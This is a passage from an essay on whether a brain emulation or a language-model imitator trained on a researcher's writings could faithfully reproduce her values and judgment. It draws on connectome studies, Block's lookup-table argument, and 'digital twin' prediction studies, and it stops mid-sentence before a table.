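A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The table shows the state of the field according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the resolution of single synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets |
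| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Brain of a female and central nervous system of a male |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain |

Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, also list the larval zebrafish among the recently mapped animals. They regard connectomes as necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a nervous system works, because the number of synapses between two neurons doesn't directly give the strength of their connection. A connectome also leaves out how easily each neuron fires, the state of its neuromodulators and how its synapses will change.

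Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of only a handful of individual animals, even among worms. A few maps can show what a typical fly's brain is like, but not what makes one fly bolder than another. This is a serious gap in the evidence about values. To test whether wiring accounts for individual differences, researchers would have to map many animals with different lasting preferences and then predict each animal's preferences from its map.

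### What the worm's wiring leaves open

The worm's wiring diagram has been available for about 40 years. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether it explains how signals travel through the nervous system. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, which gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons.

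The signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that act beyond the synapse. Experiments with mutant worms helped confirm this. A wiring diagram doesn't show this chemical signaling, which is a second reason, besides the receptor gene that makes some worms clump together, why the worm's wiring doesn't determine its behavior.

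Later models have had mixed success. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) used a simulation based on the wiring to find groups of neurons that tend to act together. These groups differed from those other researchers had derived from Randi and colleagues' signal measurements, although the two datasets covered somewhat different neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) added activity data and reproduced the behavior of a smaller set of neurons that help control movement. The wiring seems to be a good starting point for a model, but it doesn't seem to predict neural activity well enough to replace recordings.

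### What a model of the fly's brain got right

Wiring alone has been more successful in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with a simple rule for each neuron's voltage v:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T.

Here g is the input from other neurons, v₀ is the voltage at rest, and T determines how quickly the voltage returns to rest. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and changes each partner's input in proportion to the number of synapses between them. All the neurons had the same v₀, T and threshold, and differed only in their connections and in whether their predicted neurotransmitter excited or inhibited other neurons.

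When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a little-studied group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, though not when the sugar was strong. Experiments on real flies confirmed both parts.

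The researchers could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were correct. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen in which most types of neuron had no effect. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and 10 did, but so did 4 of the other 95. It was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no effect for every type would have been correct for 92. Excluding the screen, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

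The model failed for some inhibitory neurons because its neurons are silent until something activates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also failed for a neuron called Usnea, which apparently works by releasing a neuropeptide, a signaling molecule that the model doesn't include. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) accepts this as a whole-brain model but stresses how much it simplifies the neurons.

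These results are impressive, and they show that wiring can explain much of an inherited reflex. But healthy hungry flies generally extend their mouthparts toward sugar, whereas values differ between individuals and often depend on learning. The model also has no internal state, so it can't represent the difference between a hungry fly and one that has just eaten. For both reasons, it is poor evidence about values.

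### What exact wiring adds

A network's behavior may depend partly on exactly which neurons connect and partly on coarser facts, such as how many partners each neuron has. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) compares a model of the fruit fly larva's brain with 1,000 rewired versions. In each version, every neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections and the same total outgoing strength, but the connections linked different neurons.

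Rewiring hardly changed how strongly the network as a whole responded, but it did change how far activity spread. One measure of amplification was 1.325 with the real wiring and averaged 1.309 in the rewired versions. When only a few neurons received input, activity stayed within about a fifth of the real network but spread to two thirds of a typical rewired one. The exact wiring also gave unusual influence to the mushroom body, a center for learning. Therianos makes no claims about activity in living larvae, and the model leaves out spikes and neuromodulators.

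If human brains are similar in this respect, a copy built from statistics about the researcher's wiring might respond to the world about as strongly as she does but send signals to the wrong places. A suspicious result might catch its attention without reaching the circuits involved in deciding whether to publish. This is a reason to doubt that the coarser levels of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would be enough to reproduce her judgment.

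Exact wiring may not be enough either. Therianos notes that networks with identical wiring can behave differently if their neurons have different properties. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 1 whenever the researcher considers weak evidence. If its threshold is 0.8, it fires and makes her hesitate, but with the same connections and a threshold of 1.2, it doesn't fire. The crab circuits were similarly sensitive to the properties of individual neurons.

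*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) shows that a list of which neurons connect doesn't determine what a network does. In that study, a network kept the connections of a fly's brain, but training could change the strength of each one. The network learned to add numbers such as 38 and 45, a task real flies have no use for. A map that also gave the connection strengths would rule out far more possibilities.

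According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, theoretical work has found that one wiring diagram often allows many activity patterns, but that recording a small subset of the neurons can settle which is correct. This is encouraging because nobody can record every neuron in a human brain. It also fits the survey, in which recordings from the same animal raised the estimated chance of a successful emulation.

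Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, used wiring data, measurements of individual cells and recordings to build a model of about 67,000 neurons from the mouse's visual cortex. They trained it only on responses to moving stripes, but it also reproduced features of the responses to natural scenes. Visual responses are easier to test than values, however, because an experimenter can show a mouse thousands of images in an hour. Recordings of the researcher would have to include situations that engage her values, and some of the most important situations, such as a serious temptation to commit fraud, may never occur while anyone is recording.

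### Stable behavior from changing neurons

Recordings of what each neuron responds to also go out of date. Neuroscientists who follow the same neurons for weeks often find representational drift, a gradual change in which neurons respond to a given place, smell or stage of a task, while the animal's behavior stays much the same. A neuron in a mouse's hippocampus may fire at one end of a familiar track one week and in the middle the next, or stop responding to the track, though the mouse runs it as well as before.

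A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose that an action depends on the sum of two neurons' firing rates,

d = r₁ + r₂.

If the rates change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, each neuron fires at a very different rate, but d is still 4. If they change to 3 and 3, d rises to 6 and behavior may change. Drift that leaves d the same is harmless and can continue indefinitely. A brain could also tolerate drift that changes d if the neurons that receive the signal compensated, for example by giving each rate less weight.

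Drift extends the argument from noise beyond details that change from moment to moment. Details that last for days also change while behavior stays stable, so a stable value need not correspond to a fixed set of active neurons. But most of the evidence comes from animals doing simple, familiar tasks, and some apparent drift may be due to small changes in how they move or pay attention. Behavior may still depend on certain connections that stay the same.

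A copy of the researcher would need any update rules by which her brain compensates for drift, but it wouldn't have to reproduce the particular way her neurons would have drifted. Drift also makes it risky to combine data from different dates. If a builder recorded the researcher's neurons in January and mapped her synapses in June, the recordings might reflect a code her brain no longer used.

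## Whether a good behavioral imitator meets a functional standard

A builder could avoid these problems by never examining the researcher's brain. She has produced twenty years of reviews, letters and arguments, and a system trained on them might learn to respond as she would. The argument that such an imitator would share her values runs as follows:

1. A coarse functional description of a person is enough to determine her values and judgment.
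2. That description consists of her dispositions to respond to situations.
3. A good enough imitator has the same dispositions.
4. So a good enough imitator has the same values and judgment.

The evidence from drugs, genes and lesions is compatible with the opening premise but doesn't establish it. Even a summary of receptor activity is far more detailed than a list of what someone would do.

"Functional" can refer to a system's input-output function, which gives only its response to each situation, or to its internal functional organization, which also includes the states that lead to the response and how they affect each other. The distinction is similar to the one between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. An interpretationist such as Davidson can accept that only dispositions matter, but Lewis and Schroeder can't, because on their theories a desire is a particular kind of internal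 state. For them, the argument works only if matching someone's dispositions guarantees matching their internal organization.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The usual reason for doubting that dispositions determine values is that people can pretend to have values they lack. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block credits Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach with the underlying point that dispositions depend on all of a person's mental states together. An overwhelming desire to seem honest could therefore lead to the same reviews as honesty.

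Judgment seems less open to this objection. It is hard to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligence without being intelligent, and the same seems true of weighing evidence well. Block, however, devised a hypothetical machine to show that behavior isn't enough even for intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all.

In Block's example, programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in it. After each later remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, perhaps using a complete psychological theory of her. The machine can then answer anything as she might, but Block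 concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster." He argues that programmers could in principle build a robot the same way, because a being with senses of limited precision can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time.

If Aunt Bertha hates cruelty, the list contains her protests against it, but nothing in the machine weighs cruelty against anything else. The programmers could change one protest into approval and leave every other reply as it was. If Bertha herself came to mind cruelty more or less, her replies to thousands of different remarks would change. On any theory that requires an internal state with many effects, the machine doesn't share her values.

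An obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a more economical version that stores only one reply to each thing the other person might say. If half the sentences are the machine's own, it still needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

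Block replies that his machine, which looks up all its answers, only has to be logically possible, because behaviorists were making a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right, but nobody will ever build such a machine, so the example doesn't show that any real imitator lacks judgment.

Dennett proposed a revision that counts a system as intelligent if it responds sensibly without explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He adds that human minds may not avoid such growth either, but only postpone it for long enough.

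Block thinks a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems has its own intelligence, even if someone designed it, so an imitator need not be a mere echo of the person it copies. His example of an echo is a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant only because the grandmasters choose the moves. A system that repeated the researcher's stored sentences would be like him. An imitator that finds an error in a paper the researcher never saw must have worked something out itself, though that doesn't show it cares about the error.

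Block also doesn't require a mind to work as human minds do. He imagines Martians who behave just like people but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. An imitator could therefore have the researcher's values even if it reached its decisions by a different process. Block's argument rules out only some kinds of processing, including very simple searches through an enormous memory.

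Near the end of the paper, Block goes further and doubts that a computer would think even if it calculated the changing states of all your neurons. This doubt would count against emulations as well as imitators, though Block admits he hasn't fully argued for it. He also discusses a related case in which a tiny person works out your replies from a manual describing your psychology. He objects that the causal relations among this system's states don't mirror those among your mental states. An emulation is supposed to reproduce such relations, so its builder at least has an answer to this objection. The builder of an imitator would need separate evidence that training had produced those relations.

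### Observed behavior and possible behavior

Even if dispositions are enough, the builder still has to show that the imitator has the researcher's dispositions, and can observe only what it does in the situations tested.

Imagine describing every situation a reviewer could face with 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether the deadline is close, whether the author is a friend and whether the result contradicts her own work. The number of possible situations is

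2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824.

If the builder runs 10,000 different tests, they cover less than 0.001% of these situations. Real situations have many more than 30 relevant features.

Coverage isn't a fair measure if the researcher's decisions follow a simple rule. If each feature makes her more or less cautious by a fixed amount, the rule has only 31 numbers, one for each feature and one for her usual level of caution. If pairs of features also matter, it has 466, which 10,000 tests might be enough to estimate. Adding combinations of three features raises the total to 4,526. For example, she might accept weaker evidence for an urgent safety warning, except when its author would profit from it. An imitator that learned only the effects of single features and pairs would do well on most papers but fail on papers like that one.

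A statistical guarantee doesn't require covering every situation. Suppose that the imitator passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

The builder can therefore be 95% confident that the imitator fails in no more than about one case in a thousand. This could still mean ten bad reviews in 10,000. The builder would need about three million tests to bring the limit down to one in a million.

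The guarantee also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the imitator fails only when three unrelated circumstances coincide, each present in one review in a hundred. All three will occur in about one random test in a million, so 3,000 tests have only a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem. An author who discovered the combination could produce it in every submission. Crab circuits show the same danger, since they matched until heat or acid disturbed them.

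Linssen and Koene expect mechanistic models to generalize better, but they note that no model's construction guarantees useful predictions outside the context its makers built it for. Emulations therefore need testing too, though an imitator's predictions rest only on the pattern in its training data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a perfect match to the researcher's behavior in every possible situation would not determine her goals without assumptions about how she plans.

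Deciding what counts as a failure is also difficult in practice. The researcher might not give the same answer twice, so a mismatch could reflect her own inconsistency. Recent studies deal with this by asking people the same questions again.

### How well models imitate particular people

The best-known study of this kind is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on subjects such as their life story, money, work and politics. Its last question was "What do you value the most in your life?" The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

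Park and colleagues gave a language model information about each person and had it predict that person's answers. They first used GPT-4o (2024) and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). They withheld the answers the model had to predict and removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. On the remaining 150 questions, random guessing was right 35% of the time, and always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3%. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

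| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Share of the gap Opus 5.5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 67% |

The last column measures how far the model gets from the most common answer toward the person's own consistency:

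(accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3).

Published reports usually give a higher figure. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, they divide a model's accuracy by the person's own retest accuracy, so a score of 1 means the model predicts people's answers as accurately as people repeat them. The study by Park and colleagues became known for a score of 85% on this scale. But always giving the most common answer scores 59.3/79.5, or about 75%, without using any information about the individual.

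Even on the stricter measure, the newer model captured a good deal about particular people. When given only demographic facts, it matched the person's own answers 61% of the time and those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. When given the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed model 64%. Accuracy depended only slightly on the amount of interview text, falling from 69.4% to 67.1% after Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview. Three members of the team cofounded a company that develops such simulations, but only after the team had designed the study and collected the data.

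In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They used most of the answers to build a "digital twin" of each person, a language model that is given the person's answers and replies in the person's place. They then tested the twins on classic decision-making experiments and on which products people would buy. Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for the participants' own retest and 59.2% for random answers. The twins' score was 88% of the retest score, but it closed only 56% of the gap between random answers and the retest.

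These experiments are well known, so the model may have read about them in training. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants to take part in 19 further studies with 164 outcomes, many of them new. The twins mostly used GPT-4.1. The scoring gave partial credit for near misses, so random answers already scored 0.629:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
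|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Most of the twins' success came from knowing what people in general would say, so the correlation is a better test of whether they distinguished individuals. If the answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means that comparing two people's twins would correctly identify which person scored higher about 56% of the time. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none raised the correlation above 0.23.

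The results of Park and colleagues are more encouraging, perhaps because Opus 5.5 is a better model. On their data, it beat GPT-4o by about four percentage points with each kind of information. The results may also be better because their survey asked mostly about attitudes, which people had already discussed at length. Both explanations are probably partly right. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the weak results from 2025 as a permanent limit.

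### Stated attitudes and difficult choices

The researcher's colleagues rely on what she does when accuracy conflicts with something else she wants. Imitators have done less well on such choices.

In the economic games that Park and colleagues used, participants decided how much money to share, entrust to a stranger or contribute to a group. Their choices differed from the ones they made two weeks later by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Opus 5.5 had an error of 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, so the two-hour interview did not improve its predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behavior when money or reputation is at stake.

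Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested value conflicts more directly. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, and they then answered 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers from the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer would have predicted 40.7%. The interviews did help the model guess people's personality types, so they gave it some information about them.

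Su and colleagues then had a second AI model examine the errors. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favored the person's choice over the alternatives. The main problem was therefore missing evidence rather than poor reasoning. The study was small, and because participants answered each dilemma only once, some errors may reflect their own inconsistency. The researcher's archive should also be more informative than an interview because it contains real decisions about evidence, but it would still provide little evidence about conflicts she has never faced.

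When evidence about a person runs out, an imitator often falls back on the tendencies of the underlying model. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it, to prevent a flu that kills 10%. About 45% refused, but only 4% of the twins built to imitate them did. Psychologists usually treat refusal as a bias, though a person may sincerely hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If such a person's twin accepts the vaccine, it has replaced one of their values with one from the model's makers or training data. Peng and colleagues similarly found that twins matched people less well on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and seemed to favor that answer.

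Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) asked five language models and two groups of people about a physician who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the physician's moral character in the same order as people did, but saw the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The study compared the models with groups, not individuals, but it suggests that a builder who tests only the researcher's final recommendations could miss differences in how the imitator reads other people's motives, which might matter in a different case.

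All of these studies use questionnaires or short tasks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that high accuracy on recorded answers doesn't show that an imitator could pass for the person in conversation with people who know them well, or would keep matching them over time. The current evidence is therefore far from showing that any imitator has a particular person's dispositions, and its internal organization is a further question.

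### The best case for imitators

Better data and models may remove many of these errors. The most promising argument for imitators is that a system accurate enough on new cases would have to be organized like the person inside. The argument can be put this way:

1. A person could face far more situations than any imitator could store answers to.
2. So an imitator that responds correctly to new situations must use a compact rule.
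3. The most compact rule that predicts a person's behavior describes what causes it, including her beliefs and values.
4. So a successful imitator will contain states that play the same roles as her beliefs and values.

The first two steps are convincing. A table that gives the product of any two numbers below a million needs a trillion entries, while the usual method takes a few lines. For the same reason, an imitator that worked in almost every situation couldn't be anything like Block's machine. If the researcher's concern for accuracy affects how she treats graphs, friends' papers and her own mistakes, an imitator needs less capacity to represent that concern once than to learn thousands of separate habits. Such a representation would also have the many effects that an entry in a lookup table lacks.

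It is less certain that an imitator that learns a compact rule also has the researcher's own organization. There are several efficient methods of multiplying, and Block's Martians illustrate how different kinds of processing might produce the same behavior. The difference may not matter if the imitator has a state that plays the same role as her concern, since most functionalists would accept a different mechanism underneath. But the imitator could instead contain a description of her concern and use it only to predict what she would write, as a biographer can learn to predict a miser's decisions accurately without becoming a miser. Theories of valuing disagree about whether a system that always acts on such a description has the value or only represents it. An interpretationist will see no difference, while Schroeder will ask whether the description drives the system's learning.

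Training also rewards an imitator more for modeling people in general than for modeling one person. In the survey that Park and colleagues used, guessing the most common answer was about three quarters as accurate as the participants themselves were. The simplest way to predict someone is therefore to start from a typical person and make a few adjustments. An imitator of the researcher might represent what reviewers usually care about and add her tone and favorite objections, but miss the unusual scruples that earned her colleagues' trust.

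Recordings of her brain could add some of the missing constraints. Suppose that a builder trains an imitator to reduce the total error

E = E_answers + λE_brain,

where E_answers measures how badly it predicts her answers, E_brain measures how badly its internal states predict her recorded brain activity, and λ sets how much the recordings count. Two imitators that give the same answers can differ in E_brain, so the recordings could help the builder choose between them. They might also help with new situations, as the model of mouse visual cortex by Ito and colleagues suggests.

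But a low E_brain wouldn't guarantee a similar organization. An imitator could develop one part that predicts her brain activity and another that produces her answers, with no connection between them. The builder could check for this by disabling the states that predict her brain activity and seeing whether the answers change sensibly. The recordings are also limited, because ordinary scans are coarse and a serious conflict of values may never arise during one.

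To show that an imitator had learned her values, its builder would need several kinds of evidence. One useful test is to train many imitators on the same archive from different random starting points and compare them on dilemmas the archive doesn't cover. If they disagreed, the archive would not have been enough to determine her values. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the imitators could all have inherited the same tendencies from the underlying model.

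The builder could then choose dilemmas on which the imitators' predictions differ from the usual answer, record the predictions in advance and ask the researcher to respond twice, some weeks apart. On these dilemmas, the imitators should match her answers almost as often as she repeats them. Some dilemmas should require her to actually give something up, since people's choices with money at stake were harder to predict than their opinions. Others should change what she believes, for example by showing her that a check she relies on is useless, to test whether the imitators change their behavior as she does.

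Evidence from inside the imitator would have to show that these results have a common cause. If the builder found a state that seemed to represent concern for accuracy, weakening that state should make the imitator more careless with graphs, friends' papers and its own mistakes together, while leaving its knowledge of statistics intact. Weakening it should also affect what the imitator later learns, at least if Schroeder is right about desire. Even then, the builder would have shown only that the imitator has a value of roughly the right kind. To show that it is the researcher's own version of that value, the builder would have to show that the strength of the state predicts which results she considers ready to publish.

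## How much fidelity an emulation needs before it can be trusted as the person

An emulation copies the researcher's internal organization from her brain, so its builder doesn't have to hope that training will produce it. But no copy is exact, and before her colleagues rely on one, someone has to decide how large its errors may be. Engineers already have criteria for a successful emulation, but these weren't designed to determine whether a copy should be trusted as a particular person.

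### What counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked criteria for success as well as levels. The lowest criteria are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The higher ones describe working emulations.

| Criterion | What the emulation must do |
|---|---|
| 3. Functional | Produce basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4. Species-generic | Produce the full range of human behavior and learning |
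| 5. Individual | Resemble one particular brain more than any other, and keep most of that person's memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit | Fill a social role, such as a job, and at the limit pass for the person among people who know them |
| 6b. Mind | Have the same kind of conscious experience as the original |
| 6c. Personal identity | Be a continuation of the original mind |

None of these criteria covers values or judgment. A species-generic emulation could be unscrupulous, since unscrupulous people also show the full range of human behavior. A social role-fit emulation could do the researcher's job as carelessly as one of her colleagues does. Even an emulation that convinced her friends it was her might have done so only because they never asked about anything that tested her scruples.

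The individual criterion comes closest, but it only compares the copy's resemblance to the original with its resemblance to other people. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no traits describe a researcher, and that the colleague most like her differs from her on 30 of them. A copy that gets 10 of her traits wrong still differs from that colleague on at least 20, so it resembles her more than it resembles anyone else. Yet the ten errors could include her refusal to publish on weak evidence. A criterion suited to trust would be looser about some traits and stricter about others. For example, it might allow the copy to forget her schooldays but not to become more forgiving of a friend's mistakes.

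### Expert opinion on the required level

Some participants in the 2007 workshop disagreed with the consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought parts of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, though they expected most of a mature emulation to run at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals inside cells contribute. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5. The poll was informal and the workshop deliberately avoided ethics and the philosophy of mind, so the poll is best read as a historical record of what specialists expected a working brain model to need, rather than of what would preserve someone's integrity.

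Zanichelli and colleagues consulted many experts in 2025 but didn't settle on how much detail an emulation needs. Views ranged from reconstructing neurons to tracking individual molecules and their shapes. To find out, they propose measuring activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies, then testing which measurements a model can do without. Their report doesn't cover the preservation of personality.

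Work from 2026 is also divided. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) hypothesizes that relatively few biological details affect which algorithm is best for a network of neurons. This is encouraging for coarse models, but the hypothesis is about which algorithms solve a task well, and two reviewers could use the same algorithm with very different thresholds. The hypothesis also leaves out the rules by which synapses learn. Milinkovic and Aru take the opposite position and claim that the brain's scales can't be separated, which would rule out any cut-off if it held for values too.

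The detail a copy needs depends on how long it will run, and part of this disagreement may come from leaving that out of the question.

### Minutes, days and years

The forward dynamics determine how the researcher's neurons respond to a question given their present state, and the update rules determine how answering it changes those neurons. The timescales below come from Sandberg and Bostrom and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

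| Process | Typical timescale |
|---|---|
| Ion channels open and neurons fire | 0.1 to a few milliseconds |
| Synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with repeated use | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Learning changes the strength of synapses | Minutes to hours, with effects that can last for days or longer |
| Cells turn genes on and off | Minutes to hours |
| Some dendritic spines appear or disappear | Hours to days |
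| New neurons join a circuit | More than a week |
| Dendrites grow and retract branches | Months |

If an emulation only had to answer one question, accurately simulating how its brain activity unfolds might be enough. It could probably hold a conversation for some minutes, because short-term memory may depend on continuing activity and brief changes in synapses. But Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia," unable to form new long-term memories, so it might forget the methods section of a long paper before reaching the conclusions.

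Most present-day models are of this kind. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body in March 2026. The virtual fly walks and grooms itself but can't form a memory. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out long-term changes in synapses when they estimate the computing power a human emulation would require.

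Sandberg and Bostrom think a builder could probably ignore the growth of new neurons if the copy runs for only a few days. A copy that runs for years needs everything in the table that affects what the researcher would learn. Returning the copy to its starting state every evening would stop errors from accumulating, and it might work for short, separate reviews. But the copy would never learn from a mistake, and it couldn't follow a dispute that lasted all year.

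Update rules are also harder to discover. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so it shows each synapse only once, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the field largely cannot reliably track the brain's structural changes. A popular simple rule strengthens a synapse when the neuron on its input side fires tens of milliseconds before the one on its output side, and weakens it when the order is reversed, but this rule doesn't capture the effects of rapid bursts of firing. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, about 200 kinds of molecules take part in changing synapses, but many may be redundant ways of performing a few core functions. They think a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters have observed, but they leave open whether a model must also simulate networks of genes.

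### Recognizable but altered

A copy with slightly wrong update rules might be coherent and recognizable but altered, like someone who has taken a drug for years. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that the forward dynamics are robust, but learning and emotion seem sensitive to small molecular changes. Some antidepressants change how people process emotion, sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and lack of sleep disrupts their storage. If the builder got the molecular machinery of learning slightly wrong, the copy's memory, moods and personality could drift in similar ways, and it might even enter states that no living brain can reach.

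The first half of this contrast is weak because a patient who loses a hemisphere keeps another whose cells are normal in every detail, whereas a modeling error would affect cells throughout the copy's brain. Coherent speech also doesn't show that a person's judgment is intact. Koenigs's patients with frontal damage could speak and reason, but they gave unusual answers to moral dilemmas. The drug results don't isolate the update rules either. Citalopram changed the price people put on a stranger's pain within hours of a single dose, which is probably too soon for much learning. An error in the forward dynamics could therefore make a copy act as if drugged on its first day.

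Linssen and Koene report that researchers have associated better working memory with a common variant of COMT, a gene whose protein breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. But they also report that hundreds of genetic differences are associated with intelligence and that each accounts for a tiny part of it. This suggests that many small molecular differences have small effects, although a fault in the model could have a larger effect than any common variant or combine with other faults. The researcher's own variants are easy to read from her DNA, but it is hard to know what they do to her synapses.

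Long-term drug use is still a useful comparison because its effects vary from person to person. Most of the Parkinson's patients who took dopamine agonists showed no signs of an impulse control disorder, though the risk appeared to rise with time. Many people take antidepressants for years and keep their colleagues' trust. A copy that differed from the researcher as much as a medicated person differs from an unmedicated one might therefore be reliable, or it might gamble with the institute's money.

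How far a faulty rule takes the copy depends on whether anything corrects it. Suppose that the copy starts with the researcher's threshold of 0.90 for publishing a result, and that its faulty learning lowers the threshold by b each working day. Suppose too that criticism from colleagues, or some process in the brain, removes a fraction k of the accumulated error e each day:

change in e per day = b − ke.

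If b, the error added each day, is 0.0001, nobody could detect it on the first day. If nothing corrects the error, the threshold falls to 0.875 after a year of 250 working days and to 0.80 after four years. If k, the fraction of the accumulated error corrected each day, is 0.01, the error levels off at b/k = 0.01 and the threshold never falls below 0.89. The same small fault could therefore be harmless or serious depending on whether it is corrected, so a builder has to copy whatever keeps the researcher's standards steady as well as the standards themselves.

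### The person's own variation as a standard

One candidate standard is to tolerate any error in the copy that is no larger than the variation in the researcher's own judgments with sleep, mood and medication. She is a little less patient after a bad night, for example, and a little more generous when a grant comes through. This standard extends Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

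Two considerations favor this standard. Her colleagues already trust her through all this variation, so it would be odd to reject a copy for differing from her by less than she differs from herself. The standard is also stricter where she is more consistent. If her tolerance for clumsy prose changes with her mood but her attitude to fabricated data never does, the copy may vary in how it judges prose but must always treat fabricated data as she would.

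But someone has to choose which conditions count. Dopamine agonists appear to make some patients gamble compulsively, so the standard would permit almost anything if it counted every effect of every medication. It seems better to include only conditions in which her colleagues would still let her review a paper, which would cover an ordinary bad night but exclude a drug that made her reckless.

A more serious objection is that a constant bias differs from passing variation. When the researcher is tired, she may notice it and put off a hard decision until morning. A copy that is always as careless as she is on a bad day has no better day on which to catch its mistakes. Several ordinary modeling choices could create such a bias. Linssen and Koene report that overly long time steps in a simulation can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. A generic simulated body could supply the wrong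 mixture of hormones every day. Zanichelli and colleagues report a dispute over how much this would matter. Some argue that a person's temperament depends on the exact chemistry of the body, while others reply that people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else.

Even a small constant bias can make rare mistakes much more frequent. Suppose the researcher's caution varies from day to day along a bell curve, and she makes a serious mistake only when it falls below a threshold far below her average. The copy's caution varies just as much, but its average is lower. The table shows how often each would fall below that threshold. Shifts and drops are in standard deviations of her caution.

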